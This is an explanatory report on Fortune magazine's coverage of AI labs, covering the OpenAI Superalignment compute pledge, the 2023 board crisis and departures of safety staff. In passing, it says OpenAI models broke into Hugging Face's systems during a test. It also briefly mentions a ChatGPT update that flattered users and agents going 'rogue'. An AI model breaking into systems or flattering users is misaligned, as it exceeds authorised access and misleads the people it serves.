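# Fortune magazine's reporting on AI labs, safety teams and governance

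## Fortune's AI reporters, newsletter and conferences

Fortune is an American business magazine, first published in 1930 and best known for the Fortune 500, its yearly ranking of the largest American companies by revenue. Its readers are largely executives, investors and the people who advise or sell to them. It now publishes online, in newsletters and on video as well as in print, and it runs conferences. It also covers AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and the staff who work to keep those systems safe. In May 2024, for instance, it reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had never given one of its safety teams the computing power the company had promised.

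AI labs are companies, so their safety teams are a reasonable subject for a business magazine. Much of what an outsider wants to know about a safety team is what a business reporter asks about any department: how large its budget is, who runs it, who has quit, and who can overrule it. Fortune also began covering OpenAI fairly early, through its funding. In January 2020, *The ultimate guide to the state of today's A.I.* (Kahn, 2020), by the magazine's AI editor, introduced a package on AI in which Kahn had asked why Microsoft would put $1 billion into OpenAI. His answer gave as much weight to better algorithms, cloud computing and branding as to the lab's stated goal, which most researchers then thought was decades away if it was possible at all.

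### Compute, AGI and OpenAI's board

That goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work as well as people. Superintelligence would go further and be far more capable than any human. Much AI safety work starts from the worry that people could lose control of such a system.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), that a lab needs to train, run and study its models. It is expensive and always scarce, so a lab has to divide it between products, research on stronger models, and safety. A safety team without compute can write papers but cannot run many experiments on large models. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 to cofound a rival lab, Anthropic. According to Fortune (2023), Anthropic's founding principle was that language models become far more capable with more computing power, so developers have to design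 them for safety from the start.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. Donations could not cover the cost of compute, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors therefore had a duty to a charitable mission and could also dismiss the head of one of the most valuable startups in the world. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in his job within days.

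### The reporters

Jeremy Kahn has run most of this coverage. According to Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn* author page, he started his career at the magazine in 1997 and left in 2004. He was managing editor of the *New Republic*, reported from New Delhi from 2007 to 2011, and then spent eight years at Bloomberg as a technology reporter and magazine writer before rejoining Fortune in 2019. He is now its AI editor, based in London, and wrote the book *Mastering AI* (2024). MWC Barcelona's *Jeremy Kahn* speaker biography says he leads "a small team" that covers AI globally.

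Beatrice Nolan, also in London, came from Business Insider. As of early December 2026, Fortune's *Beatrice Nolan* page lists her as a senior AI reporter with a particular focus on Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI lab). She co-writes the AI newsletter and hosts a weekly video podcast with Kahn.

Sharon Goldman joined Fortune in the spring of 2024 after two years at the technology site VentureBeat, and co-wrote the newsletter with Kahn for about two years. Roush (2026) reported her departure in *Fortune’s Goldman departing to start new venture*, published on the trade site Talking Biz News on 10 June 2026, and quoted her farewell message. Within a week she had announced Ground Level AI, her own newsletter and podcast. Fortune now lists her as a former reporter, though it ran a story under her name as late as August.

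Kylie Robison covered OpenAI's investors in late 2023, Sage Lazzaro wrote many of that autumn's newsletters, and Alexei Oreskovic has written about OpenAI's nonprofit.

### Eye on AI

Fortune's AI newsletter, Eye on AI, was already a weekly in January 2020. The issue Kahn wrote that month opened with an essay, followed by regular sections for news, hires, research papers and links to Fortune's own stories, and a closing section called "Brain food". By 2023 there was also a monthly special edition. Kahn (2023) devoted the May edition, *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, to extreme risks from AI, including human extinction, and told readers at the start that the idea was controversial among experts.

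By April 2025 Eye on AI was going out twice a week, on Tuesdays and Thursdays (Fortune calls this "biweekly"), and Goldman usually wrote the Thursday issue. *Highlights from Fortune Brainstorm AI San Francisco* (Kahn, 2025) opens with the long essay, as before, followed by Fortune's own AI stories, a digest of news from other outlets, a calendar of industry events and one striking number. That issue lacks the research section and list of hires that earlier issues had.

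When the newsletter discusses safety at any length, it does so in the essay. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), from the issue of 24 November 2026, is a good example. Kahn covers the week's two big business stories, at Nvidia and Anthropic, in one paragraph, then turns to a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's own research, with a plausible range from a 30% speedup to a tripling. Kahn also notes that Anthropic had not let METR assess how much compute went to making models more capable and how much to making them safer. In 2024, Fortune had raised a similar question about OpenAI's record. Kahn then discusses proposals for slowing the whole industry down, including one by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model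 predicts text.

Such issues are a minority, at least in a small sample. Fortune's *Eye on AI* topic page shows 14 issues between 19 May and 2 July 2026, one for every Tuesday and Thursday. Kahn wrote seven of them, Nolan six and Goldman one. Going by the headlines, four are about regulation or governance, all by Kahn: Washington's new interest in regulating AI, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, and two on the US government's handling of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Nolan's issue on whether Americans should get an equity stake in AI is a fifth if public ownership counts as governance. The other nine are about business, including the return companies get on AI spending, startup valuations, the music company Suno and coding tools. No headline is about a lab's safety team. The closest is Kahn's 23 June issue on researchers leaving Google DeepMind, but it is about whether Alphabet, Google's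 parent, can keep up with its rivals.

Fourteen issues over seven weeks is a small sample, and counting headlines misses whatever appears lower in an issue. The labs' conduct takes up much more of the 15 issues in Fortune's *Eye on AI* archive from 15 April to 3 June 2025 (eight by Goldman, six by Kahn, one by Oreskovic) than of those fourteen. Kahn wrote that safety was getting "short shrift" as forecasts of AGI moved closer, and Goldman wrote that the public deserves to know when a model misbehaves. Another of her issues dealt with a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter its users, and two covered the fight over whether OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control. The newsletter follows the news, and in most weeks the news its readers need is about what AI costs and earns.

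### Brainstorm AI

Fortune also runs conferences. In that January 2020 issue, Kahn invited readers to Brainstorm AI, planned for Boston that April. The first one took place there in November 2021. *The buzz at Fortune’s Brainstorm A.I. conference* (Vanian, 2021) described an optimistic first day, with AI's risk to society as one topic among several. Andrew Moore, a Google Cloud vice president, told the audience that if 20,000 researchers could build language models the way Google and OpenAI did, the world would need many large power stations. Later editions have met in San Francisco, London and Singapore. Kahn is a co-chair. The 2026 edition, on 7 and 8 December in San Francisco, was by invitation only and cost $3,500 to attend, according to Fortune's *Brainstorm AI 2026* page.

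The conference speakers are mostly executives and investors, and this shapes what audiences hear about safety. The clearest example came on 12 December 2023, less than a month after OpenAI's board had removed Altman. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early backer of OpenAI, said that a sentient AI was about as likely to kill off humanity as an asteroid, and that China was a far larger danger. Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*, also reported that he called the directors misinformed people "applying the wrong religion". Earlier that day Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn cofounder, who had also invested in OpenAI and once sat on its board, called the affair a failure of governance. He was less dismissive of the risks than Khosla, saying that they deserved attention but that the important thing was "to not fumble the future". Fortune (2023)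 reported his comparison with the car, which he said society would never have had if it had considered only the crashes.

Robison noted that both men were early investors in OpenAI, but she quoted nobody from the board that had dismissed Altman, so her story gives one side's opinion of the dispute. It is useful mainly as evidence of what two well-placed investors were willing to say in public that month.

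Five months earlier, on 10 July 2023, Kahn had asked Amodei, the head of an AI lab, about the existential risks of AI during Brainstorm Tech, a sister conference in Utah. Amodei took the subject more seriously and sorted AI's dangers into short-term, medium-term and long-term ones.

By December 2025 the conversation had moved to the risks companies take when they deploy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. One panel discussed what happens when an agent goes rogue. Kahn noticed that many audience questions were about governing a workforce of people and agents. He was also struck that Calvin Butler, who runs the power company Exelon, preferred to be a "fast follower" and let others make the first mistakes. These are the safety concerns of the labs' customers, and they have little to do with whether a lab funds its own safety research.

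### Sponsors, partners and access

Fortune earns money from companies with an interest in AI. In early July 2026, the topic page for its Eye on AI newsletter had a "Presented By" line that showed a sponsor's logo but didn't name the sponsor in the text. An older index page for the newsletter had shown no sponsor in June.

The conferences have more backers. Accenture, a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI, is Brainstorm AI's founding partner and is listed as a sponsor for 2022, 2025 and 2026. For the December 2025 conference, Fortune (2025) also named the software companies Rubrik, Blackbaud and Workday, along with IDA Ireland, the Irish state agency that works to attract foreign investors. The other 2026 partners are Thomson Reuters and IDA Ireland. None of these sponsors is a frontier lab. They mostly sell AI products or advice to the kind of executives who attend, so any conflict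 of interest would more likely affect stories about adopting AI than stories about OpenAI's safety staff.

Sponsors appear on the conference programme. The 2024 agenda includes a breakfast session on energy for AI hosted by the Spanish utility Iberdrola, a sponsor. Kahn moderated, and one of the speakers came from an Iberdrola company. Fortune's disclosure of such ties varies. In the newsletter about the 2022 conference, Oreskovic (2022) told readers that Accenture had sponsored the event. The December 2025 issue quotes Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and in it Kahn recalls enjoying a talk about a joint venture with Accenture, but the issue does not mention the sponsorship.

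Fortune has one known agreement with an AI company, the search startup Perplexity, which launched a programme to share revenue with publishers on 30 July 2024. *Perplexity announces revenue sharing deal with publishers* (Albergotti, 2024) lists Fortune, *Time* and *Der Spiegel* among the first to join. When Perplexity's answers draw on a publisher's articles and an advertisement runs beside them, the publisher gets a share of the revenue. Perplexity's chief business officer told CNBC, in a story that NBC Los Angeles carried, that the share was a double-digit percentage. Publishers also get access to Perplexity's search technology, data on how their articles perform, and a free year of its paid product for their staff (Press Gazette, 2024). The launch followed more than a month of plagiarism accusations against Perplexity. None of these reports gives a sum for Fortune.

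Fortune also has a subtler tie to AI companies, because it interviews the executives whose companies it investigates and invites them on stage. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, spoke at the December 2025 conference. In September 2026 the magazine's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, had an exclusive interview with Altman, in which he argued for pacing AI development, accepted that AI could escape human control, and suggested that the leading companies were discussing joint action. Umoh promoted the interview in a Fortune leadership newsletter, but her piece, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, does not flatter him. She opens with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who had just accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, and writes that at some point a warning has to lead a company to do something differently.

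There is no public evidence that any of this has changed what Fortune prints, though an editor's decision not to pursue a story would leave little trace. The compute report came out about ten weeks before the Perplexity deal and concerned a different company. Fortune kept its access to OpenAI after the report, as the Lightcap and Altman appearances show. The issue of Eye on AI in which Kahn listed Lightcap first among the conference's "fabulous lineup" also included, a few paragraphs later, an item on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

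## Anonymous sources: the computing power promised to OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, and set a goal of solving superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting a superintelligence to do what people intend, within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two slightly different versions of a promise of compute. The subtitle mentions the new team and pledges 20% of the compute "we've secured to date to this effort". In the body, OpenAI pledges the same share, spread over four years, to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and adds that "we expect many teams to contribute".

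In the body, OpenAI therefore promises compute to a problem, but anyone who read only the subtitle could easily think it was promising the compute to a team, and many people did. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14*, a newsletter from that month, describes the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Salib, a law professor, likewise wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that the company had pledged a fifth of its computing resources to the team. Both also left out the words "secured to date", which limit the pledge to a fixed amount, a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023. Without them, the pledge sounds like a fifth of whatever OpenAI has at any given time, which is far more for a fast-growing company.

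OpenAI also wrote that the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and similar risks. That sentence got little attention at the time, but it is relevant to the answer OpenAI gave a year later.

### The team's end and Kahn's report

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. By that Friday OpenAI no longer had a separate Superalignment team. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported the company's account that it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago". John Schulman, another cofounder, would lead the research, according to a Wired report cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024). Schulman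 had also left by late August, when Goldman (2024) wrote about the wider departures in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to moving the researchers into the main research arm, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority there.

Leike explained his departure on X that Friday. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He gave no figures and did not mention the 20%.

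The technology site TechCrunch then reported, citing one member of the team, that OpenAI had often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* credits TechCrunch with reporting that the compute never arrived. So Fortune did not break the basic story, but its 21 May article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), added more sources, the names of two executives and a description of how OpenAI rations its GPUs.

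Kahn's central claim is that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told him this. The team got its compute through the ordinary budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Between budget rounds, researchers can ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra GPU capacity for new projects. The same sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions.

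Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win an argument about compute. One source disputed the timing and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

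The article gives this disagreement too little attention. If the five are right, the pledge may have been sincere, and the team lost out because its protector challenged the chief executive and lost. If the sixth is right, OpenAI was already failing to deliver while Sutskever was still chief scientist and a board member, so the boardroom fight cannot be the main explanation. Kahn's evidence is not enough to tell which account is right. The disagreement makes the parts the sources agree on a little more believable, since people who had agreed on a story beforehand would probably have agreed on the dates too.

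Kahn cites only one source for the claim that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. This person said that the company never told the team whether it meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but Kahn also cites a single source as saying that a shortage of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

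Kahn's article contains a small dating error that doesn't affect the compute story. Kahn writes that Leike announced his resignation on Friday, two days after Sutskever's departure. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024), also in Fortune, had already quoted Leike's post, "I resigned", on Wednesday morning and dated it to Tuesday. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates the post to Wednesday 15 May. Leike gave his reasons on Friday.

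Kahn carefully stated how many sources supported each claim, but the magazine was less careful afterwards. By 23 May, Fortune (2024) was listing "news that the company failed to provide its Superalignment team with promised compute" among Altman's recent public-relations problems. It omitted the "sources say" that had appeared in Kahn's headline two days earlier, although OpenAI had confirmed nothing in the meantime.

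### Jobs, equity and the non-disparagement clause

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity, or both. Vested equity is the stake in the company that employees have already earned, and at a startup like OpenAI it can be worth much more than their salary.

The fear about equity came from the separation agreement that departing OpenAI employees had to sign. It included a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a former employee to criticise the company. Kahn reported that under the agreement, OpenAI could claw back the vested equity of anyone who criticised it publicly or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Employees had also heard that anyone who refused to sign would forfeit their equity. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019, according to *Miles Brundage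 resigned from OpenAI*. They became public only because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that spring, refused to sign and talked to Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox, whose story appeared days before Kahn's.

Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it was rewriting its exit paperwork, and that former employees with concerns could come to him. Even if all of this is true, someone deciding in mid-May whether to talk to a reporter had to go by the signed agreement and, at best, a few days of reassurance on X.

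The clause gave Kahn's sources a good reason to withhold their names, which rules out the objection that honest critics would have spoken openly. But it does not make their claims any more likely to be true. People who have just lost their team have a grievance, and an anonymous source can exaggerate without consequences. Kahn did not say how many of the six were current employees or how many had been on the team.

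### What 20% could mean

The pledge left OpenAI room to decide when to provide the compute, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. On the most natural reading, the pledge would require it to give superintelligence alignment 20 units by July 2027. The table sets out the three schedules that Kahn's source mentioned, assuming 1 unit a year in the low years of the third.

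| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Does 1 or 2 units in year 1 break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | Yes, by a wide margin |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | No |

The first schedule makes sense only if a unit is a machine that runs all year, so that a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 machines would be used for alignment for four years. If a unit is a fixed quantity of computing time, the schedule's 80 units would be four-fifths of everything OpenAI had, and nobody thinks it promised that much.

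A team that received 1 or 2 units in its first year was behind on the first two schedules but on track or ahead on the third. OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in 2023 and 2024 and still kept its promise by 2027. More than three of the four years remained in May 2024, so "never delivered", in Kahn's headline, is a stronger claim than his sources could support. But the third schedule is hard to take seriously as a plan, because a team with four years to solve a problem needs compute early to find out which ideas work. Nobody seems to have told this team, before OpenAI disbanded it, that 17 units were coming.

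The pledge becomes an even smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. Suppose its compute doubles every year, from 100 units in the first year to 200, 400 and 800. Five units a year would be 5% of the total in the first year, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth. Even the 17 units at the end of the last schedule would be only about 2% of the fourth year's total. Over the four years, OpenAI would use 1,500 units and have to devote 20 of them, or 1.3%, to alignment. It could therefore keep the promise in full without ever using close to a fifth of its compute for alignment.

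"Secured" is vague too. It could mean only the GPUs OpenAI was already running in July 2023, or also include capacity it had ordered but not yet received.

### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

On 22 July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman with twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (U.S. Senate, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually dedicating. A footnote to the 20 percent figure cites OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's report.

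This was good for Fortune, because its anonymously sourced story was now the basis for a formal question from Congress. But the senators worded the question badly. They left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with "AI safety", a far broader category, so OpenAI could say yes without having given the Superalignment team anything.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote on 31 July that the company had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. He said OpenAI had always meant this for safety efforts across the company, not for one specific team, and was upholding the commitment. He did not say how much compute any team had received. According to NDTV, Altman posted the next day that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" and presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July.

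Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, at first accused OpenAI of rewriting history. As far as he knew, everyone, including people at the company, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment. He also objected that Kwon's wording would keep a casual reader from noticing that the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023 and that OpenAI could put off providing most of it until 2027.

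Stein-Perlman later reread the announcement and corrected himself, writing that OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and that other teams could share it. His correction supports OpenAI on one point, because OpenAI did write in 2023 that many teams would contribute, but it does not support Kwon's description of the pledge as being for "AI safety". Stein-Perlman read the pledge as excluding the near-term work of OpenAI's other safety teams. The announcement supports this reading, since it described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's efforts on current models. He still thought OpenAI had broken the spirit of the promise by refusing the team compute and never telling it when any would come.

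His corrected reading seems the best one, and it slightly weakens Kahn's report, because Kahn treats the pledge as a commitment to the team. If other groups at OpenAI were doing large-scale work on superintelligence alignment in 2023 and 2024, their compute should count. Kwon did not name any such groups or say how much compute they had used, though doing so could have answered Kahn's sources.

The senators had also asked about the non-disparagement clause. Kwon said OpenAI would not enforce such agreements against current or former employees, except where the agreement was mutual. The senators also asked OpenAI to commit to dropping any term that could exclude critics from tender offers, in which staff at a private company can sell their shares. Vested equity is not worth much if its owner can't sell it. Kwon did not address tender offers and instead repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled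 anyone's vested equity.

### The New Yorker's figure

Kahn's sources had said "nothing close to 20%" without giving a number. Almost two years later, on 6 April 2026, The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised it the same day. Tech Brew reported the investigation's finding that the team had received only about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

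In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher on the team said most of its compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this. Leike, speaking on the record, called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". Farrow and Marantz also report that when he complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

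Murati's reported remark matters more than the percentage. The other evidence is consistent with a company that meant its promise and kept putting it off. If the chief technology officer thought the promise had never been realistic, the back-loaded schedule looks like an excuse that nobody at OpenAI was relying on. But the remark comes from one reported conversation, and it doesn't show what Altman or Sutskever believed in July 2023.

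The figure is a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In the earlier illustration, the company's compute would have had to average 250 units a year, two and a half times the starting amount, for 2% of it to equal 5 units. For 1% to equal 5 units, the average would have had to be 500. Growth that fast within ten months is possible but would be surprising, so the team was probably behind even the 5%-a-year schedule. The match with the "1% or 2%" that Kahn's source mentioned in 2024 appears to be a coincidence. That source was describing one way to read the promise, while The New Yorker's four sources were estimating how much compute the team had received.

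Piedmont Exedra's fairly detailed account of court testimony by Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gives no figure for the Superalignment team's compute. She testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over whether they had abandoned the nonprofit's mission, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Campbell said that the company had become more commercial and that it would be hard to achieve the mission without the safety teams' work. She agreed that commercial products needed compute but said the mission did not necessarily need it. According to the account, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but other outlets had reported that the team was gone seven months earlier.

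The trial was unlikely to produce such a figure. The judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety of AI", according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that she cut Musk's lawyer off when he tried to bring up the New Yorker profile. On 18 May, she accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

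A different 20% figure appeared in August 2026. OpenAI had introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power needed for the work it covers. This increase has no direct connection with the 2023 pledge. On Kwon's reading of the pledge, however, OpenAI could presumably count it towards the promised 20%, along with any other safety work it does before July 2027. On the 2023 wording, OpenAI would have to argue that the monitoring helps to solve superintelligence alignment.

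### What the insiders were in a position to know

It is reasonable to treat the Superalignment team's shortage of compute as established. People who worked on or near the team would have known how much it requested and received. Six people told Kahn that OpenAI kept refusing the team's requests, four told The New Yorker how little compute there was, and Leike had complained of a shortage under his own name. Kwon had every reason to deny the shortage, but instead disputed whom the compute was for.

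The two groups of sources are less independent than they look. The team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, and some of Kahn's six sources may well be among The New Yorker's four. The ten sources could be as few as six people, most of them from one unhappy part of the company. The second investigation adds a number and a named witness, but no sources with a different view of the budget.

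The team also could not see the rest of the budget, so its members would not necessarily have known what other groups were spending on alignment or what McGrew and Murati planned for 2026. They could report that a request for GPUs had been denied but could only guess why, and every AI lab has to turn down some requests. A record of how much compute each OpenAI team has received in each quarter since July 2023, and of the total OpenAI had secured by that month, would answer most of these questions. OpenAI presumably has such a record, since it sets the budget every quarter, and the senators' first question gave it an opportunity to publish the figures.

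## Named sources and documents: OpenAI's board crisis, departures and restructuring

Fortune's compute report relied on anonymous sources. Much of its other OpenAI coverage is based on a named witness or a document, so readers can check more of it. Altman's firing is a partial exception, because the document in that case, the board's announcement, explained very little.

### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It made Mira Murati interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the president, as chairman. Brockman quit within hours. By Monday morning the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft had announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman. By that night 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to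 follow them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). On Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, though Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that he now faced an internal investigation.

Fortune's *Sam Altman* and *OpenAI* topic pages together list 30 stories from the first four days, 28 of them under staff bylines. The other two came from news agencies. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023), from the Associated Press, gave Brockman's version. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023), from Bloomberg, reported that talks had stalled over the make-up of the board.

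A staff byline does not guarantee original reporting, and several of the 28 headlines are about what Elon Musk or Marc Andreessen said. In one, dated 19 November, Altman is already back in his job, which was wrong that day unless an editor rewrote the headline later. On the first afternoon, Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, was careful to credit each theory about the firing to the journalist who had suggested it, and she offered none of her own.

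Fortune also did some of its own reporting. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) cites two sources with direct knowledge who said that some investors were exploring a lawsuit against the board. Forbes had reported the idea over the weekend, and The Irish Times heard it from several people a day later, so the investors were almost certainly considering it. Altman's return removed the reason to sue, and the investors might not have won anyway. Minor Myers, a law professor quoted by Carrier Management (2023), pointed out that OpenAI answered to a nonprofit and that nobody was quite "in the seat of an injured investor".

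Fortune's editor-in-chief, Shontell (2023), wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the staff letter. If so, the revolt was less spontaneous than it looked. But she named neither the firm nor a source, which makes this the weakest of Fortune's own claims from that week. Her account of the employees' motives was better supported. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and she thought the sale was "as good as dead" without Altman.

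Fortune's best evidence was financial. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) cited documents seen by the magazine showing that OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion but, according to Semafor, had paid only a fraction of it. Kahn reasoned that although Microsoft had no seat on the board, it could withhold cash and computing power until the directors gave in. He wrote that if Altman returned, it would probably be because of Microsoft's chief executive.

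Altman's return does not prove Kahn right about its cause. The threat by 97% of OpenAI's staff to leave would have put pressure on the directors whatever Microsoft did with its money.

The board's reasons for removing Altman are still disputed. Fortune (2023) wrote in its newsletter on 20 November that the trigger was "not entirely clear", and mentioned Altman's plans for a chip venture and a possible disagreement over the pace of AI development. It also quoted Shear's denial that the board had removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Shear took over after the decision, so he was passing on what the directors had told him.

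Fortune later leaned further towards safety as the cause of Altman's firing. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, attributed the firing to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety". She also cited Karen Hao's reporting in the *Atlantic* that Murati and Ilya Sutskever had each doubted in 2023 whether Altman should lead the company to AGI. These reported doubts are good evidence that senior colleagues distrusted him. They don't show that a dispute about safety triggered the firing, though distrust and safety are hard to separate at a company that expects to build AGI.

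Fortune gave the directors' side less space. The headline of a 7 December 2023 story by Robison is about a replaced director's complaint that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

### Kokotajlo's count

Nine months after the crisis, Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. Goldman published the interview on 26 August 2024. AGI safety here means techniques for keeping a future AGI from causing a catastrophe. Goldman treats the people who work on the safety of current models as a separate group.

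Fourteen out of 30 is 47%, so the "nearly half" in her headline is correct. But both figures are approximate, and in a group this small a slight error changes the percentage noticeably. A fall from 28 to 17 would be 39%, and a fall from 32 to 15 would be 53%.

Goldman lists eight departures: the cofounder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Sutskever and Jan Leike had left in May. That month Fortune (2024) also named three others who had gone: Kokotajlo himself, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking. With 13 people named, the figure of 14 is at least plausible, though Kokotajlo may have counted different people.

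He told Goldman he thought they had left because they were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products and sales. He suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on anyone trying to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He had doubts before the board crisis, but said the removal of three safety-minded directors "sealed the deal".

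He acknowledged that he could not speak to the reasons for every resignation. When he said that Altman and Brockman seemed to be "consolidating power", he added that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. He had left in April, so he presumably learned of the later departures from friends at the company or from public announcements.

Fortune's editors added a statement from OpenAI to the story a day late, on 27 August, but left in the older line that OpenAI had not responded. In the statement, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute the count or offer another one.

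Goldman also gave the views of three prominent sceptics, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. They think that the safety community exaggerates AI's threat to humanity, that AGI is decades away, and that a fixation on it will produce laws that stifle innovation. If they are right, the departures matter less. Goldman reported that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, but she did not say whether OpenAI had hired any replacements.

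Fortune's writers dropped the number's qualifications when they repeated it. A month later, Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, reported Kokotajlo as saying that half of "the company's AI safety staff" had left. In October, Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that it "had become clear" that around half of the "safety-focused staff" had gone, without mentioning Kokotajlo. Rounding 47% up to half matters less than describing a broader group than the one counted. The original 30 never included the staff who try to stop ChatGPT from helping someone write malware, though the count was not limited to the Superalignment team.
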